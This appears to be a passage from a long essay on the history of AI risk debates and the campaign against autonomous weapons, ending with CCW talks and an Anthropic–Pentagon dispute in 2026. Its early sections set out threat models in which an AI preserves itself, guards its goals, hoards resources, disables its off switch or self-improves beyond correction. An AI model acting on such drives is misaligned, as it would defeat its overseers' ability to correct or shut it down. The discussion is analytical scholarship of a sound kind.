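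One objection is that such an intelligent machine would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people is wrong. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to fully understand them. This seems right about what is possible. But Bostrom conceded in a footnote that he was describing which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy they would be to build, so the thesis leaves open which goals engineers are likely to produce.

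His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, generalised Omohundro's drives. Some aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them:

- staying in existence
- keeping their final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- improving their technology
- acquiring resources

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He wrote that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

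Even a modest goal might not stop a machine from acquiring resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering more resources to check its count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if the machine gave up nothing it valued by checking, it would have no reason to stop. Bostrom also qualified the argument, noting that an agent without easy ways to gather resources might not find it worthwhile, and that one facing equally powerful rivals might behave in ways nobody yet understood. He doubted that inconsistent beliefs were as harmful to an agent as Omohundro had implied, since an agent loses little by them if it never meets a bookmaker who can exploit them.

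*Superintelligence* (2014) concluded that, without special precautions, "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Critics have attacked the reasoning behind this. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom relies on the possibility of final goals so stable and overwhelming that everything else the machine does serves them. A system with weaker or conflicting goals would be harder to predict. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to test what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. They tended to preserve their desires and keep their options open. But Gallow did not find a general bias towards the other instrumental goals Bostrom listed, and concluded that the result supported the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

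### Whether correction could keep up

A bad goal would matter less if people could notice and fix it, but Yudkowsky thought they might have too little time. An AI that became better at writing AI software could rewrite itself, and the improved version could do so again. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many other atoms each splitting atom causes to split. If the average is 0.9, the reaction dies out, but at 1.1, fifty rounds multiply the rate about 117 times. A small difference in that average can decide whether the uranium stays warm or explodes.

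Nobody knew the corresponding number for AI. Each improvement might make the next one easier, but the easy improvements might also run out. Some computer scientists called the idea of indefinite self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", because attempts to build such a program had failed for half a century. That record was some evidence against the idea in 2008, though the programs were far weaker than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* accepts that an AI could become an existential risk once its makers can no longer change its goals, but rejects the comparison with a chain reaction.

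Yudkowsky admitted he had no precise calculation. He considered sharp jumps in intelligence likely and argued that a plan should work whether or not one happened. Safety work done for a sudden jump would still be useful if progress was slow, while a plan that relied on slow progress could fail with no second chance. This is his best argument on the point, because it requires only that a jump be possible. But it does not show how much effort to spend on that possibility when other harms are certain.

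In a long online exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as a book, the economist Robin Hanson argued that such a jump was unlikely. He doubted that one project could so quickly outgrow the rest of the world, and expected gains to spread among many competitors.

### The profession's verdict

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent critics of fears about superintelligence, also took part, but Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not.

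After months of discussion by email and phone, panel members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) stressed that the comparison was limited, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

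One of the panel's three subgroups examined the pace of AI and the fear of losing control. It reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. But members agreed that research into verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

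Another subgroup dealt with shorter-term challenges. It wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly, and it warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn about its victims. The third studied ethical and legal issues, including who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake in medicine or weapons targeting. The study covered concerns that separate movements later took up.

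Existential risk researchers mostly remembered the scepticism, and complained that the panel had published no argument for it. The interim report recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not give that rationale. When asked later whether the panel had made progress on sharing it, David McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup, said that many people had supported the wording. But he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction within a few decades, and said he was trying his hardest to cause one. Horvitz compared the fear that a virtual receptionist might take over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a jumbo jet, but he too had mixed feelings.

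The complaint was fair. The closest thing to a reason in the report was slow progress, which was not a rebuttal to an argument about what would happen once machines became capable enough. The panel's authority came from its members' expertise, but at least one of the members best placed to explain the verdict did not fully agree with it.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes too far in the other direction by presenting the panel as an example of "AI Risk Deniers". He uses the term for people who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use, and compares them to those who deny climate change. The panel does not fit that description, because it asked for research on verification, malware and liability.

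By 2015, Selman's account had changed. His slides for a talk called *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman) recall that the panel saw no great urgency and that its members found the warnings from outside the field alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed someone would supply a description of the world. Once systems could see and hear, engineers could connect those methods to them. Selman added that researchers had not predicted the success of neural networks, which many had abandoned.

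This is one chairman's impression, not a survey. Sharkey had based much of his case on what machines could not see. The advance that began to weaken that part of his case also, by Selman's account, made Selman's colleagues take the danger from capable systems more seriously.

Selman still found no consensus about what to do, and did not claim that human-level AI was close. Common sense remained an unsolved problem. He gave the example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where a reader knows at once that "it" means the table. Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year programme of studies. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he included loss of control among 18 suggested topics and wrote that researchers should address people's anxieties even if they were unwarranted.

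### Bishop's artificial stupidity

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI might redesign itself at an increasing rate and supersede humans, who evolve slowly. Mark Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths in London and a member of ICRAC, responded in New Scientist with *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. Bishop accepted that if a computer program could reproduce the whole human mind, a runaway process would eventually follow. He gave three reasons for denying that any program could.

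The first was that computers don't understand anything. Bishop relied on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person's answers look sensible to a Chinese reader, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand what it processes either.

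Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are good. If a room could answer questions about Chinese stories competently without understanding them, another might produce competent plans for breaking into a bank. The theft would do the same harm whether or not the room understood the plans. Many philosophers dispute Searle's argument, but even if it is sound, it concerns whether a machine understands and sets no limit on what the machine can do.

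Bishop's second ground was that computers are not conscious. He argued that if running a program made a robot conscious, consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in a cup of tea. Most people reject that conclusion, so he thought they should also reject machine consciousness. Consciousness might entitle a machine to moral consideration, but it has even less bearing on danger than his first ground, because an unconscious machine could still disable its off switch. Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system does not require it to feel anything. Yudkowsky had already pointed to natural selection, which produced eyes and wings without a mind.

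The remaining ground, that computers lack mathematical insight, is different because it seems to predict something computers will be unable to do. Bishop took it from the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that mathematicians reach some of their most certain proofs by a process no algorithm could carry out. If Penrose is right, machines' abilities would be limited, and perhaps also the science and engineering they could do without people.

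The results of 2026 largely removed that limit. In October an internal Anthropic model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in logic, with no human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had also refuted it, with a machine-checked proof. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The same month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, a question dating from the 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both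 proofs came with computer-checkable versions.

A defender of Penrose could reply that his claim was about how people come to see mathematical truths, and that a machine might reach the same theorems in another way. That may defend Penrose's claim, but it doesn't support Bishop's use of it, because if these systems have no insight, they have settled some of the hardest questions in mathematics without it.

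The proofs do not prove Omohundro right either. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers to help with the calculation. The proof has since arrived without this happening, so a system can evidently be very good at mathematics without seizing everything within reach. But Minsky imagined a machine that pursued its goal by any means available, and a program that answers a mathematician's question need not work that way.

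The philosopher Luciano Floridi was as dismissive as Bishop of the fear of superintelligence, but he offered different evidence. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), he called true AI "utterly implausible" and pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught within 16 hours to praise Hitler. Tay, he wrote, worked "no better than kitchen paper", soaking up whatever people poured on it. He urged readers to stop worrying about science fiction and attend to AI's actual challenges. Tay was a good example of harm from an incapable system, but its failure showed very little about what later machines would be able to do.

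Bishop's alternative has lasted better than his three grounds. He thought Hawking was right that machines could threaten humanity's future, but for the wrong reason. He argued that poorly designed autonomous weapons, facing one another without human intervention, could rapidly turn a tense situation into a catastrophe, even if they were no more intelligent than people. Selman, who took the prospect of advanced AI far more seriously, had a compatible view about what to do. He thought AI researchers could agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the technology inside them, such as face recognition, which already existed.

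## The campaign against autonomous weapons and its support among existential risk researchers

Selman was right that AI researchers could agree on a ban. In July 2015 thousands of them signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. Arms control campaigners had been making much the same demand since 2009, and for the first three years almost no established organisation would help them.

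### How the coalition formed

After founding ICRAC, its members asked organisations that campaign against inhumane weapons for support, but the organisations refused. In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, writes that they refused because they expected people to dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up fears borrowed from Hollywood.

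At ICRAC's Berlin meeting in September 2010, most participants backed a ban on developing armed autonomous robots and limits on remotely piloted drones such as the Predator. The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* called the participants "fruitcake fear-profs" and said that nobody serious had listened to Sharkey.

Article 36, a British organisation specialising in the law of weapons, was the first to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that a weapon triggered by the presence of its victim can rarely distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Human Rights Watch followed in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe Human Rights Watch as a gatekeeper, an organisation so established that its choice of issues largely determines which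 ones get attention. They date the issue's political progress from Human Rights Watch's involvement.

Most of *Losing Humanity* argues that robots could not obey the laws of war, but it also describes two dangers that would remain even if they could. Political leaders might go to war more readily if their own troops were safe, and a dictator could use robots against the population without worrying that the robots would change sides, as soldiers sometimes do.

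The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch led and ICRAC helped to found, launched publicly in April 2013. It wanted governments to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army relied on them. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Asaro, by then one of its spokespeople, still summarised the policy as "Ban them" in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020).

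### What it took from earlier campaigns

Many of the organisers had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer think the organisers copied those campaigns too closely, though Sauer belongs to ICRAC and criticises the campaign as a supporter. The campaigners reused the argument that the weapon cannot spare civilians and the demand for a treaty banning it. They also kept open the option of leaving the CCW if its members could not agree.

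Negotiating a weapons ban outside the CCW had worked before. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began in 1992, collected figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and it published lists of the governments for and against a ban. When the CCW produced only weak rules, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Only governments that supported a ban could vote in those talks, and a two-thirds majority could decide. They had a treaty in December 1997, after 14 months. China, India and Russia stayed away. Norway later led a similar process on cluster munitions.

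Much of what had worked against landmines was no use against autonomous weapons. Campaigners had no victims to photograph, and autonomous weapons would never leave a characteristic wound, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An armed drone can look the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets. No government took the lead as Canada had on the landmine treaty. In 2020 only 30 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) supported a ban, most of them from the global South.

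A closer precedent was the ban on blinding laser weapons, which CCW members adopted in 1995, before the weapons were in general use. Its supporters objected to lasers blinding soldiers, an injury people could easily imagine, and never had to argue that the lasers would miss. The Red Cross gathered medical and legal experts to persuade governments privately, and the United States went from opposing the ban to being a leading supporter.

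Rosert and Sauer propose dropping the effort to define a forbidden class of weapon. They want governments to write a duty of meaningful human control into the laws of war instead. The phrase, which Article 36 introduced, means that a person, not a machine, makes the decision to use force. They would also keep the talks in the CCW but press its members to decide by majority vote. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) instead urged governments to find another forum, after almost ten years of talks with "no tangible results".

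### Whether "killer robots" frightened people

The campaign's name looks odd, because the campaigners had worried about seeming to peddle science fiction. Carpenter, who had followed the issue since 2007, studied how they came to choose it. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events.

Carpenter found that journalists had used Terminator references for years before the campaign existed, so the organisers could not have avoided them. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, told her that it was best to mention science fiction, get it out of the way and move on to the real world. The campaigners chose a friendly robot called David Wreckham as their mascot. They spoke to diplomats and military lawyers about proportionality and human control. At the first UN meeting of experts, in May 2014,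 Carpenter heard no campaigner invoke the Terminator from the floor. The speakers who did were defending the weapons and used it to suggest that their opponents were hysterical.

Critics had accused the campaign of scare tactics, and Carpenter tested the accusation in 2013 with a survey of 1,000 Americans. She reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked half the respondents about autonomous weapons in dry military language and the other half about "lethal robots". She also asked whether they supported the campaign, using either its real name or a description of it as a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and the wording made almost no difference. It also didn't matter whether people had seen *The Terminator* or were reminded of it before giving their opinion.

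With 500 people in each group, a gap of up to about six percentage points could arise by chance. The survey might therefore have missed a small effect of the name, but it is good evidence against a large one. Opponents of the weapons mostly gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and for someone to answer for mistakes. Some feared that tyrants would use the weapons.

It is less clear how firmly people held these opinions. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) describes a later experiment that tested the limits of the opposition Carpenter had found, for example by telling some people that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives. Aguirre, who wants a treaty, conceded that opinions can easily change and that most people probably understand the subject poorly.

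The name may have done more harm among governments than among the public. Rosert and Sauer argue that it made the weapons sound futuristic, which let opponents call the talks premature. Discussion of blinding lasers had stalled in the 1970s because they were likewise seen as "future weapons" and napalm seemed more urgent.

### From machines that miss to machines that hit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought a different argument to the campaign. In Nature in May 2015, he predicted that physical constraints such as range and speed would limit autonomous weapons more than any fault in their software would, which was almost the opposite of what Sharkey had been saying for eight years.

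The July 2015 open letter focused on what autonomous weapons could do if they worked, and hardly mentioned mistakes. Its signatories, who included Russell and Hawking, called the weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. They expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they would need no rare materials and any serious military power could mass-produce them. They predicted that terrorists and warlords would then buy them on the black market. The letter described the weapons as ideal for assassination, subjugating populations and killing a chosen ethnic group, which would require them to tell people apart.

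In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute showed its short film *Slaughterbots* in Geneva, where CCW members were meeting. In the film, a company executive demonstrates to an applauding audience a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones against politicians and student activists, a plot that depends on the drones identifying their targets correctly.

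This wasn't entirely a new fear among arms control campaigners. For Gubrud, fear of very capable AI and opposition to autonomous weapons belonged to one arms control project long before the Future of Life Institute existed. He wrote about "artificial general intelligence" and automated arms production in 1997, worked with Altmann on the military dangers of nanotechnology in 2002, and later joined ICRAC. He published a commentary for ICRAC on the Pentagon's November 2012 directive on autonomous weapons within a week of its release. The following year, he summed up American policy in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as "full speed ahead". He also wrote a working paper with Altmann on how to verify compliance with a treaty.

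The institute supported the Campaign's goal but never formally joined it. The Campaign sought a comprehensive ban, while Aguirre's priority was lethal weapons aimed at people. He worried less about machines that attack tanks or bases, since their targets are more likely to be military, and he saw no need to prohibit automated missile defences.

### Bogosian's case against a ban

Not all existential risk advocates were persuaded. In August 2017, after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts had asked the UN for a ban, Kyle Bogosian wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that readers should not support it. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and effort, and many work on existential risk. Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, disclosed that he had just begun working on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, which had funded Arkin, and said his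 opinions predated the proposal.

He argued that artillery already kills by procedure. An observer requests fire, a second team checks the coordinates, and a gun crew carries out the order. None of them considers whether the killing is moral. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were poor, and in his view an engineer could be blamed in the same way. This is a fair description of armies, and it weakens the claim that a human soldier always supplies moral judgement. It is a weaker reply to Sparrow, whose example is an aircraft that attacks people even though everyone followed good procedures.

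Bogosian judged autonomous weapons mainly by how many people would die. Campaigners worried that governments would fight more wars if they risked fewer soldiers, but he replied that the same reasoning would condemn body armour and medics. In a later, longer post he calculated that if civilians are half of those who die in war, replacing all soldiers with robots would halve the deaths in each war, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. If civilians are three quarters of the dead, total deaths would rise if the number of wars grew by more than a third.

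Bogosian's calculation assumes that both sides replace their soldiers with robots. His figures for the Iraq war are about 4,800 coalition deaths, 35,000 Iraqi combatant deaths and 100,000 civilian deaths. If only the coalition had used robots, total deaths would have fallen by 3.4%, and a 3.6% rise in the number of such wars would cancel that gain. Bogosian accepted that the campaigners' worry made more sense for wars of this kind. But he doubted that making Western governments more reluctant to fight them would be good, because he thought stabilisation operations did good at least half the time.

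In the later post he also wrote that, as far as he could tell, no serious analysis had judged whether autonomous weapons would be a good development. When a reader asked whether he was dismissing everything Russell had written, he answered that by serious analysis he meant a full weighing of advantages and disadvantages. That narrower complaint was reasonable, since the 2015 letter acknowledged in half a sentence that robots could spare soldiers' lives and did not estimate how many. He tentatively concluded that the weapons were more likely to be good than bad, but allowed that a neutral position was defensible.

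### Aguirre's three reasons for one

Aguirre published his post in November 2020 because he had the impression that many effective altruists thought the issue unimportant. He had not yet read Bogosian. He argued that a treaty would be practice for governing AGI, that autonomous weapons would make a major war more likely, and that some of them would be weapons of mass destruction.

The argument that autonomous weapons offer practice for managing an AGI race rests on the similarity of the two problems. Both involve rival governments, secrecy and pressure to race, and in both cases people may lose control of systems they cannot predict. Institutions that could manage an AGI race would have to be built, and existing forums on AI mostly avoid military questions. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons looked like the easiest place to begin. Few companies were yet making money from them, and avoiding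 an arms race in them came top when the Future of Life Institute polled leading AI researchers on a list of principles.

A long reply to his post, evidently by Bogosian, argued instead that if the aim is to learn how to develop dangerous AI responsibly, a ban removes the chance to practise. Others in the existential risk community doubted that the lessons would apply to AGI, because a company might build it for commercial reasons, and a treaty about warfare would then be the wrong tool. They also feared that a poorly drafted rule would waste governments' and companies' goodwill. A requirement for human approval, for instance, might be met by someone in an office pressing "confirm" without understanding the decision. Aguirre granted that the treaty would matter less if AGI came from private companies. He expected one agreement to make the next easier, but gave no evidence that it usually does.

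Another question in the sceptical reply was what the landmine treaty had taught anyone about AGI. Aguirre said the convention against biological weapons was a better comparison. Each side of the campaign chose a precedent that matched the danger it had in mind. Landmines are objectionable because they kill indiscriminately, and biological weapons because a small group can use them to kill so many people.

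Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army. He assumes that small armed drones could cost $100 each, that half would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and he cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead would kill 200,000 people in central San Francisco. At $80 million, that warhead would also cost $400 per death, not counting the billions needed to develop it.

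This argument depends heavily on the success rate. If one drone in 20 succeeded, each death would cost $4,000 and 100,000 deaths would cost $400 million. Aguirre also assumes that the last drone is as likely to succeed as the first, although people would take shelter once an attack began. The sceptical reply made this point and added that defences would improve along with the weapons. Aguirre answered that his critic was imagining better defences without better attacks, and that having to protect every public place would itself be a heavy burden. Neither man had evidence about whether attack or defence would prevail, so the $400 figure is best read as an illustration.

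But the argument does not depend on autonomous weapons matching nuclear weapons. Bogosian had earlier told a worried reader that bullets were cheaper than drones. The reader replied that the main cost of shooting someone is labour, which autonomy removes. This reply is a better version of Aguirre's point because it explains why a group too small to fight a battle might still commit a massacre. Aguirre added that these weapons would be more tempting to use than other weapons of mass destruction, because they would leave a city standing and could pick out an ethnic group or a list of named people. Better target recognition would have answered part of Sharkey's complaint, but it makes this danger worse.

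### The chance of a larger war

Aguirre's third argument involves the most potential deaths. He estimated that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people, and cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the probability of one over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 140 million.

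His general rule is simple. Let *N* be the number of soldiers' lives that the weapons save, *M* the number of people a nuclear war would kill, and *d* the amount by which the weapons raise its probability. They cost more lives than they save if

*d* × *M* > *N*

With 50,000 soldiers saved and a billion people at risk, *d* needs to be only one in 20,000.

The sceptical reply tried to raise the estimate of lives saved. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts that involved states, so cutting those deaths by a quarter would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. But its author also suggested middle values of 4 billion deaths and a 10% probability, or 400 million expected deaths. On those figures, raising the risk from 10% to about 10.02% would offset the lives saved. He conceded that escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had counted.

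Nobody can measure a change that small, and Aguirre assumed the 10% increase rather than deriving it. The rule would also favour building autonomous weapons if they made nuclear war slightly less likely, so the conclusion depends on whether they would raise or lower the risk.

He expected a rise because of how autonomous weapons would interact. An army wants to know what its own weapons will do. Once they face other autonomous weapons, however, designers have to make them faster and also less predictable, because an enemy can exploit any behaviour it can predict. Two such forces might start fighting in a way that neither government intended, and too quickly for anyone to intervene. Better AI would not help, because each side would use it to surprise the other.

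Bogosian thought a clash between machines would be less politically charged, because a government can accept money for a destroyed robot but not for dead soldiers. He also argued that fast automatic defences would discourage surprise attacks. The sceptical reply was to ask how the same weapons could both risk a dangerous escalation and seem safe to the people using them. Both could be true in different conflicts, since striking a militia that cannot retaliate carries little risk for the attacker, but a standoff between two large armies could escalate dangerously.

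Aguirre's mechanism is the more convincing of the two, at least for a standoff between major powers, because compensation can only be arranged after the fighting ends. But it supports his proposed ban less than he suggests. The danger comes mostly from weapons that fight other weapons, whereas he would first prohibit small weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, he proposed negotiated limits, such as on human control and the spread of the technology. Preventing the war that dominates his calculation would depend more on those limits than on the ban.

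### Who gives the orders

Bogosian thought campaigners should worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to save a government, and in 2019 they helped bring down rulers in Sudan and Bolivia, but robots built to obey would not refuse. He judged the overall effect uncertain, since many rebellions make things worse, but saw some risk of lasting autocracy. One reader agreed with most of his post but thought he had underestimated what autocrats would do with such weapons. A reader of Aguirre's post argued that a permanent totalitarian regime might itself count as an existential catastrophe, so political stability is not always a gain.

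Bogosian proposed replacing the campaign's concerns with the danger that governments would use autonomous weapons against their own people, but *Losing Humanity* had raised that danger in 2012. It is one of the clearest cases in the debate of harm from a capable system, because the robots do what their owner wants. He favoured a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to attack their own country's people, and admitted that autocratic governments might not adopt it. Aguirre had also pointed out that a weapon that can refuse an unlawful order might refuse a lawful one, and its commanders could lose control of it, while a weapon that never refuses removes an obstacle to atrocities.

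## Weapons rules in Geneva and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Campaigners who wanted a ban, and people like Aguirre who also wanted negotiated limits, had to persuade the CCW's members or accept a treaty without most of the countries that build these weapons. The convention is mainly a framework for five protocols on particular weapons and their remnants, the newest from 2003. Adding another requires every member's consent, so a single government can block it. A government that is content to have no treaty can therefore wait while the others offer it concessions.

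### Twelve years of talks

CCW members held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a group of government experts. In 2019 the group produced eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In December 2021, members failed to agree on treaty talks at a review conference, which the CCW holds about every five years. Two years later, they told the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, but left open whether it would be a treaty.

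The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the central sentence changed over the week. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the sequence is specific:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
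| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly set out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
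| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The alternative verb raised on Thursday came from the 2023 mandate, so it would have sent the experts back to the task they had just finished. The final text goes slightly further by requiring them to draft a whole instrument rather than just elements of one.

The change of verb in the Geneva text may matter less than the absence of the word "convention". In 2019 Russia sponsored a UN resolution that directed a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The Geneva text commits members only to "an instrument", which could turn out to be a political declaration, and any member can still veto the result in 2028.

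### Who wanted a treaty and who stopped it

Stop Killer Robots has published two very different counts of the countries that support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count as 98 halfway through the conference, while another of its statements gives 130. The CCW has only 128 members, and several of them opposed a treaty, so the larger figure must include countries outside the convention. It is probably a running tally of positions that governments have taken in any forum. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, with three against, but that vote committed them only to further talks.

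The figure of 98 is the best indicator for the conference. If all 98 states were CCW members, they made up 77% of the membership, well above the two-thirds majority that could decide matters in the landmine talks.

Accounts of who blocked negotiations differ mostly in emphasis. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a swissinfo report that lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but in his account of the last hours only Russia objects, first to "negotiate" and then to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Løvold also writes that both governments had been weakening the draft earlier in the week.

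These accounts are compatible. Both governments opposed binding rules, and Russia also held out against the wording that came closest to them. Under the consensus rule, either government could have blocked a treaty alone. But the final sessions were closed, so the details come from what delegates said in the corridors, not from a public statement by either government.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement", and Stop Killer Robots said delay puts civilians at risk. Existential risk researchers and arms control campaigners were therefore still on the same side in Geneva, eleven years after the open letter.

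### Which ban answers which danger

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed two bans in 2021, and most later proposals contain a version of one or both. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second would prohibit using autonomous weapons against people. The Red Cross would allow other autonomous weapons with limits on, for example, the kind of target, the area and how long the weapon operates.

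The first ban mainly addresses incapable systems. An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will strike cannot obey the principle of distinction, and engineers could meet the requirement by building a more dependable weapon. The palm-sized drone in *Slaughterbots* might easily meet it, because its makers know whom it will kill. The second ban would forbid that drone no matter how accurate it was, but would still let machines attack occupied tanks and warships.

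Human control is a third common demand, and it works differently again. The table compares the three rules on a mistake, a deliberate atrocity and an accidental war:

| Proposed rule | A weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier | A weapon kills the people on a dictator's list | Two automated forces start fighting by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systems that people cannot understand, predict or control | Helps, until the machine improves | Does not help | Helps, if it covers weapons that are unpredictable by design |
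| No machines that target people | Helps | Helps, in an armed conflict | Mostly does not help |
| A person decides on each use of force | Helps, if the person notices the mistake | Helps only if the person refuses | Helps, at the cost of speed |

The last column shows why the first ban applies to capable machines as well as stupid ones. Aguirre expected designers to make weapons unpredictable on purpose, and such a weapon might be excellent at fighting and still fail the test.

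A CCW text could do little about a dictator who uses armed robots at home, because the convention covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not riots or ordinary policing. The forum where campaigners have spent twelve years therefore largely can't address Bogosian's main worry, which is also one that *Losing Humanity* raises.

### Anthropic's two limits

Nine months before the conference, a dispute over autonomous weapons broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and is known for warning that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

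The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

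On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

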